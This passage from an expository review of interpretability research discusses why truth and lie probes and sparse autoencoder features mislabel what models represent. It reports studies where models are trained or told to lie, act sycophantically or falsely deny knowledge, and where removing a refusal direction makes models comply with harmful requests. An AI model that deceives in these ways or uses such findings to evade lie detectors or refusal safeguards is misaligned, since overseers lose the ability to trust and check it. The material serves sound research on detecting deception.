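$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

The labels alone guarantee the sum, so the result holds for any model at any layer. Jayabahu confirmed it to within rounding error on 751 combinations of model and layer, but this only checks that the code is correct.

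By this identity, a truth probe that scores 0.1 on a model that lies scores 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer, and the fitting data give no reason to prefer one label to the other. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The probe's ranking still contains information about truth, because reversing it would give a score of 0.9.

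### The scores in the game

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on the game three times with different random seeds, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. All three models answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, just before the answer, the truth probe fitted on ally trials ranked held-out rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006 ± 0.005 (mean and standard deviation over the three runs).

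A second probe, fitted on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. Truth and the prescribed answer differ on every rival trial, so a direction that follows the prescribed answer no longer fits the labels.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 1.000 |
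| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models did not learn the game properly. They told allies the truth but gave every rival the same bit, which was false about half the time by chance. Their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 and did not reverse, so aliasing does not always make a probe follow the prescribed answer. Something else about the model determines whether it does. The two Llama-3.1-8B models in the table started from the same weights and played the same game, but their probes scored 0.056 and 0.815. Their training differed only in step size and batch size.

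Jayabahu looked for a simple rule to predict which reading a probe tracks, but neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted the order of the scores. Depth has some effect. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials correctly in the middle of the network, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. A probe near the output would be expected to follow the answer, because the activations there have to determine what the model will write. But a model that makes no errors always gives the prescribed answer, so these data can't show whether the probe tracks the answer the task prescribes or the one the model is about to give.

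On four reward-trained models, the directions of the mixed-fitted and ally-fitted probes had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer. An exact reversal would give −1, so the mixed-fitted probe is also not just the ally-fitted probe reversed.

### One set of trials at 0.080 and 0.986

Fitting a new probe for each condition can produce a similar reversal without retraining the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B instructions to deceive rivals in fifteen wordings, ranging from a hint to an absolute order, and fitted a probe on one of them as a reference. For each of the other fourteen wordings, Jayabahu compared this frozen probe with one refitted on that wording's ally trials.

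The frozen probe never scored below 0.875 on rival trials, while the refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000. Someone who saw only the refitted probes' scores might wrongly conclude that some wordings invert the model's representation of truth. On the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly and so passed the usual check for the label "truth", but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

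The model's behaviour does not explain the spread in the probes' scores. Under two of the wordings, it lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Whether to freeze or refit a probe depends on what is being tested. Refitting tests whether some direction carries the information, while freezing tests whether the original direction still does. Jayabahu took a mixed-fitted direction from the original game and applied it to a version in which the model had to work out the bit for itself. The frozen direction scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. Because a label describes one particular direction, the frozen probe tests the label more directly.

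### A bit the model must work out

The main weakness of the game is that the prompt states the bit. A direction that recovers the bit perfectly may reflect a copy of the input that the model has carried forward rather than a belief about what is true. In Gemma, the bit was already readable at layer 4.

The version with an unstated bit was meant to test this. A prompt might give queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and define the bit as 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Changing "fewer" to "more", or swapping the queues, flips the answer, so the model has to combine the rule with the numbers. The mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is good evidence that it was not copying a word from the prompt. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on two of the four phrasings and froze it, it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 on.

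Probes fitted on ally trials also reversed in this version of the game, but less sharply, scoring 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B at layer 40. These models lied on only 55% and 64% of rival trials, respectively, and reward training never produced a model that lied reliably in this version. The near-zero score therefore applies only to the game with the stated bit.

The comparison between the two fitting methods isn't quite fair either, because the mixed-fitted probe had 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe had about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat the experiment with equal numbers. The score of 1.000 shows that the bit remains recoverable, but we don't know how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. This matters less for the fourteen wordings, since both probes there were ally-fitted.

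Recovering the bit also does not show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu added the mixed-fitted direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. In the instructed Gemma, the mixed-fitted direction better deserved the name "truth", but it moved the answers much less than the ally-fitted direction did at the layer tested.

### What ordinary lie probes are fitted on

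Researchers want lie detectors that work in real conversations, where what is said isn't always simply true or false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined a common method for building them, which begins with true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The researcher presents each statement as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe is fitted to distinguish the two instructions. The researcher leaves the last five tokens of each statement out of the probe's input so that it can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

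The probe is fitted to data labeled by whether the prompt asked for deception. People call it a deception probe because they assume the instruction produces an intention to deceive, but the fitting data doesn't distinguish the instruction from the intention. Probes of this kind have worked well outside their fitting data. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported scores of 0.96 to 0.999 on several tests of strategic deception.

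Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe's score depends mostly on the wording of the instructions used to fit it. They fitted 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, and the facts explained 2.5%. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe fitted with the standard instructions scored 0.374. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697, although the researchers picked that pair after seeing the results. Probes fitted on examples from the test sets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets. The model's activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in nearly every set, but probes fitted with generic instructions to deceive often did not pick it up.

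When a model writes its own replies, two numbers give the degree of aliasing. Suppose half the trials carry an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, and the model lies at rates $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$. Jayabahu points out that "the instruction asked for a lie" and "the model lied" then agree on a share

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

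of the trials. The two labels match whenever the model obeys. On rival trials in the game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed a plain order every time and $\gamma$ was 1. After a mere hint it lied only 3.8% of the time, and $\gamma$ fell to 0.519. So an obedient model, which sounds ideal for collecting examples, gives data that cannot separate the instruction from the lie.

### Flattery and dishonesty on request

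Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested truth probes on two sets of lies in which the usual signs of falsehood do not all occur together. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and fitted their probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes scored above 0.95 when tested on the kind of truth they were fitted on, and they also did well on the other kinds.

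For the expectation-inverted set, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied true and false statements as its replies. Because the user now expects falsehoods, the researchers count the true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should therefore score near 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes fitted on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which fits neither description. A probe fitted on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, as would be expected if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

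The sycophantic set used multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers first asked the model each question on its own. They then asked again with an invented biography attached, such as that of a Stanford physics professor who is confident that the answer is D. If the model switched from its original answer to the one favored in the biography, they counted the reply as a lie. Each lie had an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, except that the person described favored the model's original answer. The model switched only 8.5% of the time, so the lies are among its less typical replies.

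Scores on this set were also about 0.55, and they changed little when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly. In that subset, every sycophantic answer is false and every honest one is true, so a probe that detected literal truth in general should have scored well. The label "true" was evidently too broad for what the probes had detected in simple statements of fact.

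The model's training also affects how well probes transfer. Probes fitted on the four non-ethical kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama-3.3-70B that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. The two versions have different weights, so this difference comes from a change in the network itself, unlike the difference between a frozen and a refitted probe.

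### Conspiracy theorists and phlogiston chemists

A model playing a character can contradict what it normally says. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. People checked the 8,916 answers. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as the default assistant. They then tested eight linear probes from earlier work, which differ mainly in the data used to fit them.

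Most of these probes seemed to work at first, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer had come from the assistant and every false one from a character, so a probe could score well by detecting the character prompt. To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt. For example, the flat-earther prompt was followed by either the flat-earther's own reply or the assistant's correct one.

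Another test, of compliance, uses questions where the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one follows it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". The table lists AUROCs for some of the probes.

| Fitting data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
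| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, affirmed and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The "Did you lie?" probe failed because of the character prompt, under which a true answer is both unlikely and contrary to the prompt's instructions. The failure was not due to the artificial setting, in which the model did not write the assistant's reply while in character. When Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, which is just as artificial, the probe scored 0.991.

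The last row is the researchers' own probe. To the recipe in the row above, they added questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No", given when the correct answer is yes. On these examples the obedient answer differs from the true one, much as the prescribed answer does on rival trials. The added questions also introduced a new topic, the symbols of chemical elements, but a version without that topic did equally well, which suggests that the conflicting instructions caused the improvement. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is better evidence than the perfect score on the compliance test, because the researchers designed the fitting data with the confusion between obedience and truth in mind.

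Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) got a more reassuring result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, with a probe fitted on 800 true and 800 false statements. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used the probe to score claims that are false today but that the figure would have believed. Even after they fine-tuned the model on in-character answers, the scores of these claims moved only 0.05 of the way from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones. Prompting alone also changed the scores little. However, the claims came from the user, so the model was not asserting them. They acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

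### Fitting on everything

Critics of truth probes have taken their failure to transfer between domains as evidence that models represent truth separately in each domain and have no general representation of it. Ying and colleagues reply that the fitting data may have been too narrow to find the general direction. When they fitted one probe on all their domains together, including both sets of lies, it did well on every domain and about as well as the best probe fitted on a single domain.

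The reply refutes the claim that no shared direction exists. It also supports the simple explanation of label failures, since fitting the probe on better data was enough, with no change to the network. But the label "true" is still wrong. In the expectation-inverted set, true statements count as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth would have failed there. The all-domain probe must measure something closer to honesty by the standards of the conversation.

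Its training data also included examples from every domain on which the researchers tested it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for probes tested on domains missing from their training data. On six sets of lies and honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on one set averaged 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the other five. Fitting on five sets and testing on the sixth gave 0.850, so more varied training data narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

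Most of the remaining gap came from one set, in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer. Other probes have also done badly on these lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, report 0.14 and 0.13 for a standard probe at two depths of Mistral-Small-24B. A probe fitted within the set reached 0.94 and 0.95, but it read activations from a follow-up question, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Al Zami and colleagues found that one recipe for fitting a probe gave 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.936 at layer 40.

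Even the high scores on this set are hard to interpret. Of its 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers are not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues built one of their detectors from the difference between role-played characters who hide their knowledge and characters who are candid about it. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know, so "denies knowing" would have been a better label for it than "lies".

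A related detector did worse when it was built from more varied questions. Al Zami and colleagues used role-played characters' answers to 150 questions of many kinds, and the detector averaged 0.881 across the benchmark, compared with 0.911 when built from the best single family of questions. The drop was mainly on the hazardous questions, and chiefly due to new examples in which an honest character truthfully says "I don't know". These examples separate a denial from a lie, so part of the earlier score probably came from the wording of the answers.

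It is hard to know when the fitting data have separated enough descriptions. Von Klinski and colleagues used two tests besides compliance, one in which the false answer is more likely and one in which it matches a character's private belief. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests. It scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. By the identity from the ally and rival game, this equals a score of 0.829 for detecting agreement with the character, even though the probe had passed a test designed to rule out such probes.

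## Sparse autoencoder features and the text they are learned from

Text affects the labels of sparse autoencoder features in two ways, even though nobody chooses which properties the autoencoder should find, as they would with a probe. The text used to train the autoencoder determines which features it learns, and the text used for labelling determines what people call them. These are often different collections, and both may differ from the text on which people later use the labels.

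Training on a collection $D$ reduces the average squared error of the reconstruction,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\lVert a(x) - \hat{a}(x)\rVert^2.$$

A pattern that is rare in $D$ adds little to this average, so the autoencoder gains little from having a feature for it.

Patterns that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose a model has a direction $d_1$ for food and a direction $d_2$ for instructions, but the only food writing and the only instructions in $D$ are recipes. If both are always present to the same degree, the activations contain only multiples of $d_1 + d_2$. One feature along that sum reconstructs them as well as two features would, with a sparser code. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* points out more generally that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always co-occur. This resembles the perfect aliasing of the ally trials,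 except that it affects the feature itself, before anyone writes a label. Assembly instructions for a wardrobe would partly activate the merged feature, whether its label was "food" or "instructions".

A feature's label can fail on new text for three reasons. The autoencoder may have no feature for the concept, so the labeller has to use a related one. It may have a suitable feature, but someone chose or labelled features using the wrong text. Or the model may have changed since the labelling, so the same text now gives the feature a different value. These failures can look the same to someone who relies on the label, but a missing feature requires a new autoencoder, a bad label requires better labelling data, and a changed model requires rechecking every label.

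### The refusal feature that web text did not supply

In many chat models, a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues found it in 2024 by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This direction is a rare test case for autoencoders because researchers know in advance that a good one ought to find it.

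In the same year, researchers used it to compare two autoencoders for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model now mainly of historical interest. Both autoencoders had 32,768 features and learned from the same middle layer's activations on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile and the other used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They put the Pile's web text into the model's chat format too, so the format alone can't explain the results.

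On general measures, each autoencoder was moderately better on its own kind of text. On conversations, the chat-trained one explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web-trained one explained 75%. On the Pile, the chat-trained one explained 74% and the web-trained one 81%. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. It took more than 32 features from the web-trained autoencoder to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat-trained one.

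The researchers then took the feature closest to the refusal direction in each autoencoder and removed it while the model answered 100 harmful instructions. If $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, this means replacing every activation vector $a$ with

$$a - (a \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

Removing the chat-trained feature prevented more refusals than removing the web-trained one, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

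The two features would also have received different labels. The chat-trained feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model's refusal. The web-trained feature was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seemed to respond to any mention of harm. Someone searching the web-trained autoencoder for a refusal feature would have found this one, and better labelling would not have made it a refusal feature. The researchers' explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features covers only the broader pattern.

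The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations (from before chat training) on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. These results come from one small model, with a single autoencoder for each combination of model and text. The removal test measured only whether the model stopped refusing, so it doesn't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

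Training a sparse autoencoder on more relevant text does not always make up for what its features miss. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Their test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. No single feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even among the examples used for fitting. A combination of about 20 features could, but on the unfamiliar prompts it did clearly worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. Adding the prompts used to fit the probe to that chat data made no significant difference.

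Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues fitted them on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{a}$ instead of the original activations $a$. The autoencoder must therefore lose some information about harmful intent, which relabelling its features could not recover. The results don't explain why there is no single good feature. The model may have no unified concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many smaller concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn.

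Two autoencoders can also differ when they learn from the same text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point, then matched each pair's features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if the two matched directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, a model without chat training, 29% of features were shared when the autoencoders learned from text the model had generated itself. About 22% were shared for each of two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% for a third, which suggests that unfamiliar text makes features less stable.

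Text generated by the model had no such advantage over ordinary web text. On Llama 3.1 8B, two autoencoders trained on the same text shared between 9% and 11% of their features, whichever of the three collections Cho and colleagues used. About nine in ten labelled features would therefore have had no close counterpart in the second autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features, but that training on more activations makes reproducibility more likely.

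### Five kinds of answerable question

Sometimes the autoencoder has a useful feature, but researchers choose a different one because of the labelling data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) started with the label "answerable" and searched for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question, rather than starting with a feature and writing a label for it. They used a chat-trained Gemma 2 model and public autoencoders with about 131,000 features each.

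For the search, they used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages followed by questions. The passage contains the answer in half of the examples. They turned each feature into a simple classifier by fitting a scale and an offset to its activation, and kept the features that classified best. They then tested these on four other collections:

- IDK, which has short passages and questions in a similar style to SQuAD
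- BoolQ, which has passages and yes/no questions
- equations such as $n \times t$, where the prompt may or may not give a value for every variable
- questions about the age of either a famous actor or a person with an invented name

At layer 31, the best features reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. Several of the features also did well on the equations. Only a few did well on IDK or on the questions about actors, and performance on BoolQ was poor. The linear probe also did badly on the questions about actors, so the problem is not limited to autoencoders.

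When Heindrich and colleagues searched the autoencoder features separately for each collection, every search found at least one feature with more than 80% accuracy on that collection. Some of the 131,000 features will score well by chance, but on the smallest collections, with 484 and 600 examples, chance alone would take the best feature to only about 60%. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, the equations and the actors were different from those found by searching SQuAD.

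"Answerable" can mean that a passage contains a fact, that a variable has a value, or that the model has heard of an actor. SQuAD tests only whether a passage contains a fact. A feature that responds to this could be labeled "answerable" on SQuAD even if it has nothing to do with what the model knows about actors. The autoencoder may also have no feature for answerability in general.

Five rephrasings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so small changes in wording did not cause the failures. Groups of up to five features did better than the best single feature on SQuAD, but no better elsewhere. When the researchers searched for features using BoolQ instead, the results on other collections were often considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples all pair a passage with the question from a similar example, so they represent only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

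### A refusal feature in English and Japanese

An exploratory experiment posted on an online forum seemed to show that a feature's meaning reversed between languages. The author translated 200 pairs of harmful prompts into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, gave them to Gemma-2-2B-IT, and had another model judge whether each reply was a refusal based on its first 30 tokens. For each of about 16,000 features, the author fitted a logistic model that predicts refusal from the feature's activation. Feature 14018 had a coefficient of +0.979 in English and −0.787 in Japanese, so higher activation was associated with more refusals in English and fewer in Japanese.

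The statistical evidence is weak. The English result has a p-value of 0.014, which about one irrelevant feature in 70 would reach by chance, and the author did not correct for testing thousands of features. The Japanese p-value of 0.999 comes from a test for a positive relation only. A test for a negative relation would give 0.001, which is stronger evidence than the English result, but the author picked this feature from dozens that had correlated with refusal in English. Features chosen for a high score in one sample also tend to score lower in the next, even in the same language, and the experiment had no second English sample to measure that drop.

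The reversal may not come from the feature. A reader of the post suggested that Japanese refusals might open with a polite preamble, so that the 30 tokens end before the refusal. The judge would then miss some refusals in Japanese but not in English. Also, no person checked the translations.

Even if the reversal is real, the feature may mean the same thing in both languages. Suppose it responds to mentions of weapons. If the English prompts that the model refuses are mostly about weapons, the coefficient will be positive. If the model answers many of the same prompts in Japanese but refuses others, the coefficient could be negative, even though the feature still responds to weapons. The mistake would be labeling the feature "refusal", because the coefficient only measures how activation and refusal vary together over a set of prompts.

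The refusal direction appears more stable than this feature. Ivanova (2026) reports in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that the direction largely carries over between languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

There is much better evidence that the surroundings of a request affect which features respond to it. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied 1,000 English prompts in six ways and measured the effect on 27 autoencoders for eight language models. Some variations left the request unchanged but added irrelevant context or put it in a new format. Others made small changes to words or punctuation. Added context and new formats produced the larger recurring changes in every autoencoder and, on average, for every prompt. The changes were also predictable. Features that the researchers selected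 using some variants changed in the expected direction 95% of the time on other variants, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changing ones.

These changes can affect a safety filter built from features. Mei and Ma fitted linear classifiers to detect unsafe prompts on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then varied the prompts while keeping the classifiers, models and autoencoders fixed. Up to 20 features per case, chosen because they changed consistently, accounted for 43% of the total size of the features' effects on the classifier's score in Gemma and 56% in Llama. A label written from bare requests would leave out part of what determines a feature's value.

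### Chat training and feature drift

If a developer trains a model further, a feature can give a different value for exactly the same text. With the same encoder $z_i$, feature $i$ before and after chat training is

$$f_i^{\text{base}}(x) = z_i\big(a_{\text{base}}(x)\big), \qquad f_i^{\text{chat}}(x) = z_i\big(a_{\text{chat}}(x)\big).$$

The feature keeps its number, its direction and usually its label, but it is now a different function of the text. The two models differ internally, unlike Putnam's duplicates.

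Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied this change in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on the base models, using web text, then applied them to the chat models, where reconstruction remained fairly good. Changing the text from web pages to conversations raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and changing the model as well added another 2–3%. The change of text had the larger effect, as in the earlier refusal experiment.

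A good reconstruction does not mean that the same features are active in both models. Galichin and colleagues ran the models in each pair on identical web text and selected the tokens on which their activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Of the features active in either model on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. This selection exaggerates the typical difference, because it excludes the tokens on which the activations were more similar. But the text was the same for both models, so the difference must come from the chat training.

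They then looked for features connected with refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each version, they ranked the features by how much more active each feature was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 features in the chat model were also in the top 64 for the base model. Someone who had labelled the other 59 by studying the base model would have had less reason to connect them with harmful instructions.

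The features from the chat model's list also influenced refusals much more. The researchers used each list to approximate the refusal direction, then added the approximation to the chat model or removed it.

| Features used to approximate the refusal direction | Cosine similarity to the true direction | Safe replies to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
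| Top 64 in the chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Top 64 in the base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before the removal, nearly all the chat model's replies to harmful prompts were safe. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training gives existing features new uses instead of creating new features. The interventions are better evidence that existing features gain new uses than that no new features form. The approximation has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captures only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could include directions for which the base autoencoder has no feature.

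The comparison of the two lists also doesn't isolate the effect of training. The chat model received each instruction in its chat template, and the researchers read its features at the template's last token. The base model has no template, so they used a plain format and read the features at a line break. Mei and Ma found that changing the format alone can alter which features respond, so some of the 59 features may be on the chat model's list because of the template. The test on identical web text avoids this problem but doesn't involve refusal.

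### How new text rotates the active subspace

The activations of a language model are not spread evenly in all directions, and the directions that matter most depend on the text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, use this to explain why an autoencoder trained on one kind of text may serve poorly on another. Their account starts from the second-moment matrix,

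$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,a(x)^{\top}\big],$$

which records the average product of every pair of activation values over a body of text. The eigenvectors of $M$ are directions at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each is the average squared activation along it, so sorting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest ranks the directions by how much activity they carry. The first $r$ directions span the active subspace for that text.

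Let $M_{\text{old}}$ be the matrix for the autoencoder's training text and $M_{\text{new}}$ the matrix for some other text. Each has an active subspace, described by a matrix $\Pi$ that projects any vector onto it. The distance between two subspaces is $\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$, where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This distance is 0 for identical subspaces and $\sqrt{2r}$ for subspaces at right angles. Lim and colleagues prove that

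$$\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}} \rVert_F \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1} > 0.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the eigengap of $M_{\text{old}}$, the difference between the last eigenvalue included in the active subspace and the first one left out. A large gap keeps the subspace stable. If the gap is small, the directions on either side of the cutoff have almost equal eigenvalues, and a slight change of text can swap them.

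The proof limits how much activity is lost when the new subspace replaces the old one on the old text. This loss is at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}$ times the squared distance between the subspaces. Because the new subspace is the best choice for the new text, any loss on the old text must come from the difference between the two matrices. The loss is therefore at most the distance between the subspaces times $\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$. Dividing both limits by the distance gives the bound. The bound is an upper limit, so a change of text may rotate the subspace much less.

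The faithfulness gap is the distance between the new active subspace and the subspace of the $r$ strongest directions in the autoencoder's decoder. If the decoder matched the old active subspace exactly, the bound would apply to the faithfulness gap too. Lim and colleagues measured how close the match is with $r = 64$, where the largest possible gap is 11.31. They tested both autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar networks trained to predict the output of part of a layer from its input.

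| Text | Autoencoder, GPT-2 Small | Autoencoder, Pythia-1.4B | Transcoder, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training text | 9.76 | 9.95 | 5.89 |
| Newer web pages | 9.75 | 10.20 | 6.17 |
| Financial filings | 10.98 | 11.10 | 9.79 |
| Prompts meant to cause hallucinations | 10.95 | 11.03 | 9.97 |

The active subspace rotates when the text changes. In GPT-2 Small, at the autoencoder's input layer, the distance between the subspaces for the training text and for financial filings was 10.33, close to the maximum. But rotation explains only part of the autoencoders' gap, which was already large on familiar text and grew by at most 12%. It explains the transcoder's gap much better, since that gap grew by up to 69%.

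The small percentage for the autoencoders is slightly misleading because the scale is compressed near its maximum. The decoder's strongest directions cover a share $1 - \Delta^2/2r$ of the active subspace, where $\Delta$ is the gap. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, this share falls from 26% on familiar text to 6% on financial filings, whereas 64 random directions would cover about 8%. But the autoencoder has 24,576 features in a space of 768 dimensions, so its weaker directions can still help rebuild what the strongest ones miss.

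A correct description of what activates a feature remains correct after a rotation of this kind, because the model and the encoder stay the same. However, the features as a whole can account less well for the model's activity, so a set of accurate labels could give a poor picture of what the model is doing with a financial filing.

Lim and colleagues also propose a repair that uses about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text to rotate the decoder's directions towards the new active subspace and then refit them. They leave the encoder unchanged, so every feature keeps its activations, but they warn that this does not guarantee the same meaning or causal effect, because both depend on the decoder's directions. In one GPT-2 example, where the next word was "American", they measured how much three features together raised the scores of nationality words relative to other words. The total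 was −0.55 with the original decoder and +1.39 with the repaired one. The features' activations were identical, so a label based only on activating examples would have been the same with either decoder.

That example is not typical. In a broader test, the researchers used the original decoder to choose features for nationalities, first names and professions, then measured the features' effects on new prompts. Between 93% and 96% of the effects kept the same sign after the repair.

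## What label scores and statistical guarantees leave untested

Researchers often publish a label with a score that measures how well the label predicts the unit's behaviour on examples the labeller did not see. A high score is evidence only about text like those examples, so the label may not hold in general. Some common scores also barely change when a label is far too broad or far too narrow.

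### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023. A language model reads the label and a new passage, then predicts how active the unit will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied this method to autoencoder features. A label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predicted activations tended to fall slightly when the real ones rose.

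Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less, because the model only has to sort examples. In detection, the model is given the label and a mixture of passages, and has to pick out those that activate the unit. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked, and has to judge whether those tokens activate the unit. A label such as "medical writing" might do well at detection and badly at fuzzing, because it identifies the right passages but not the right words.

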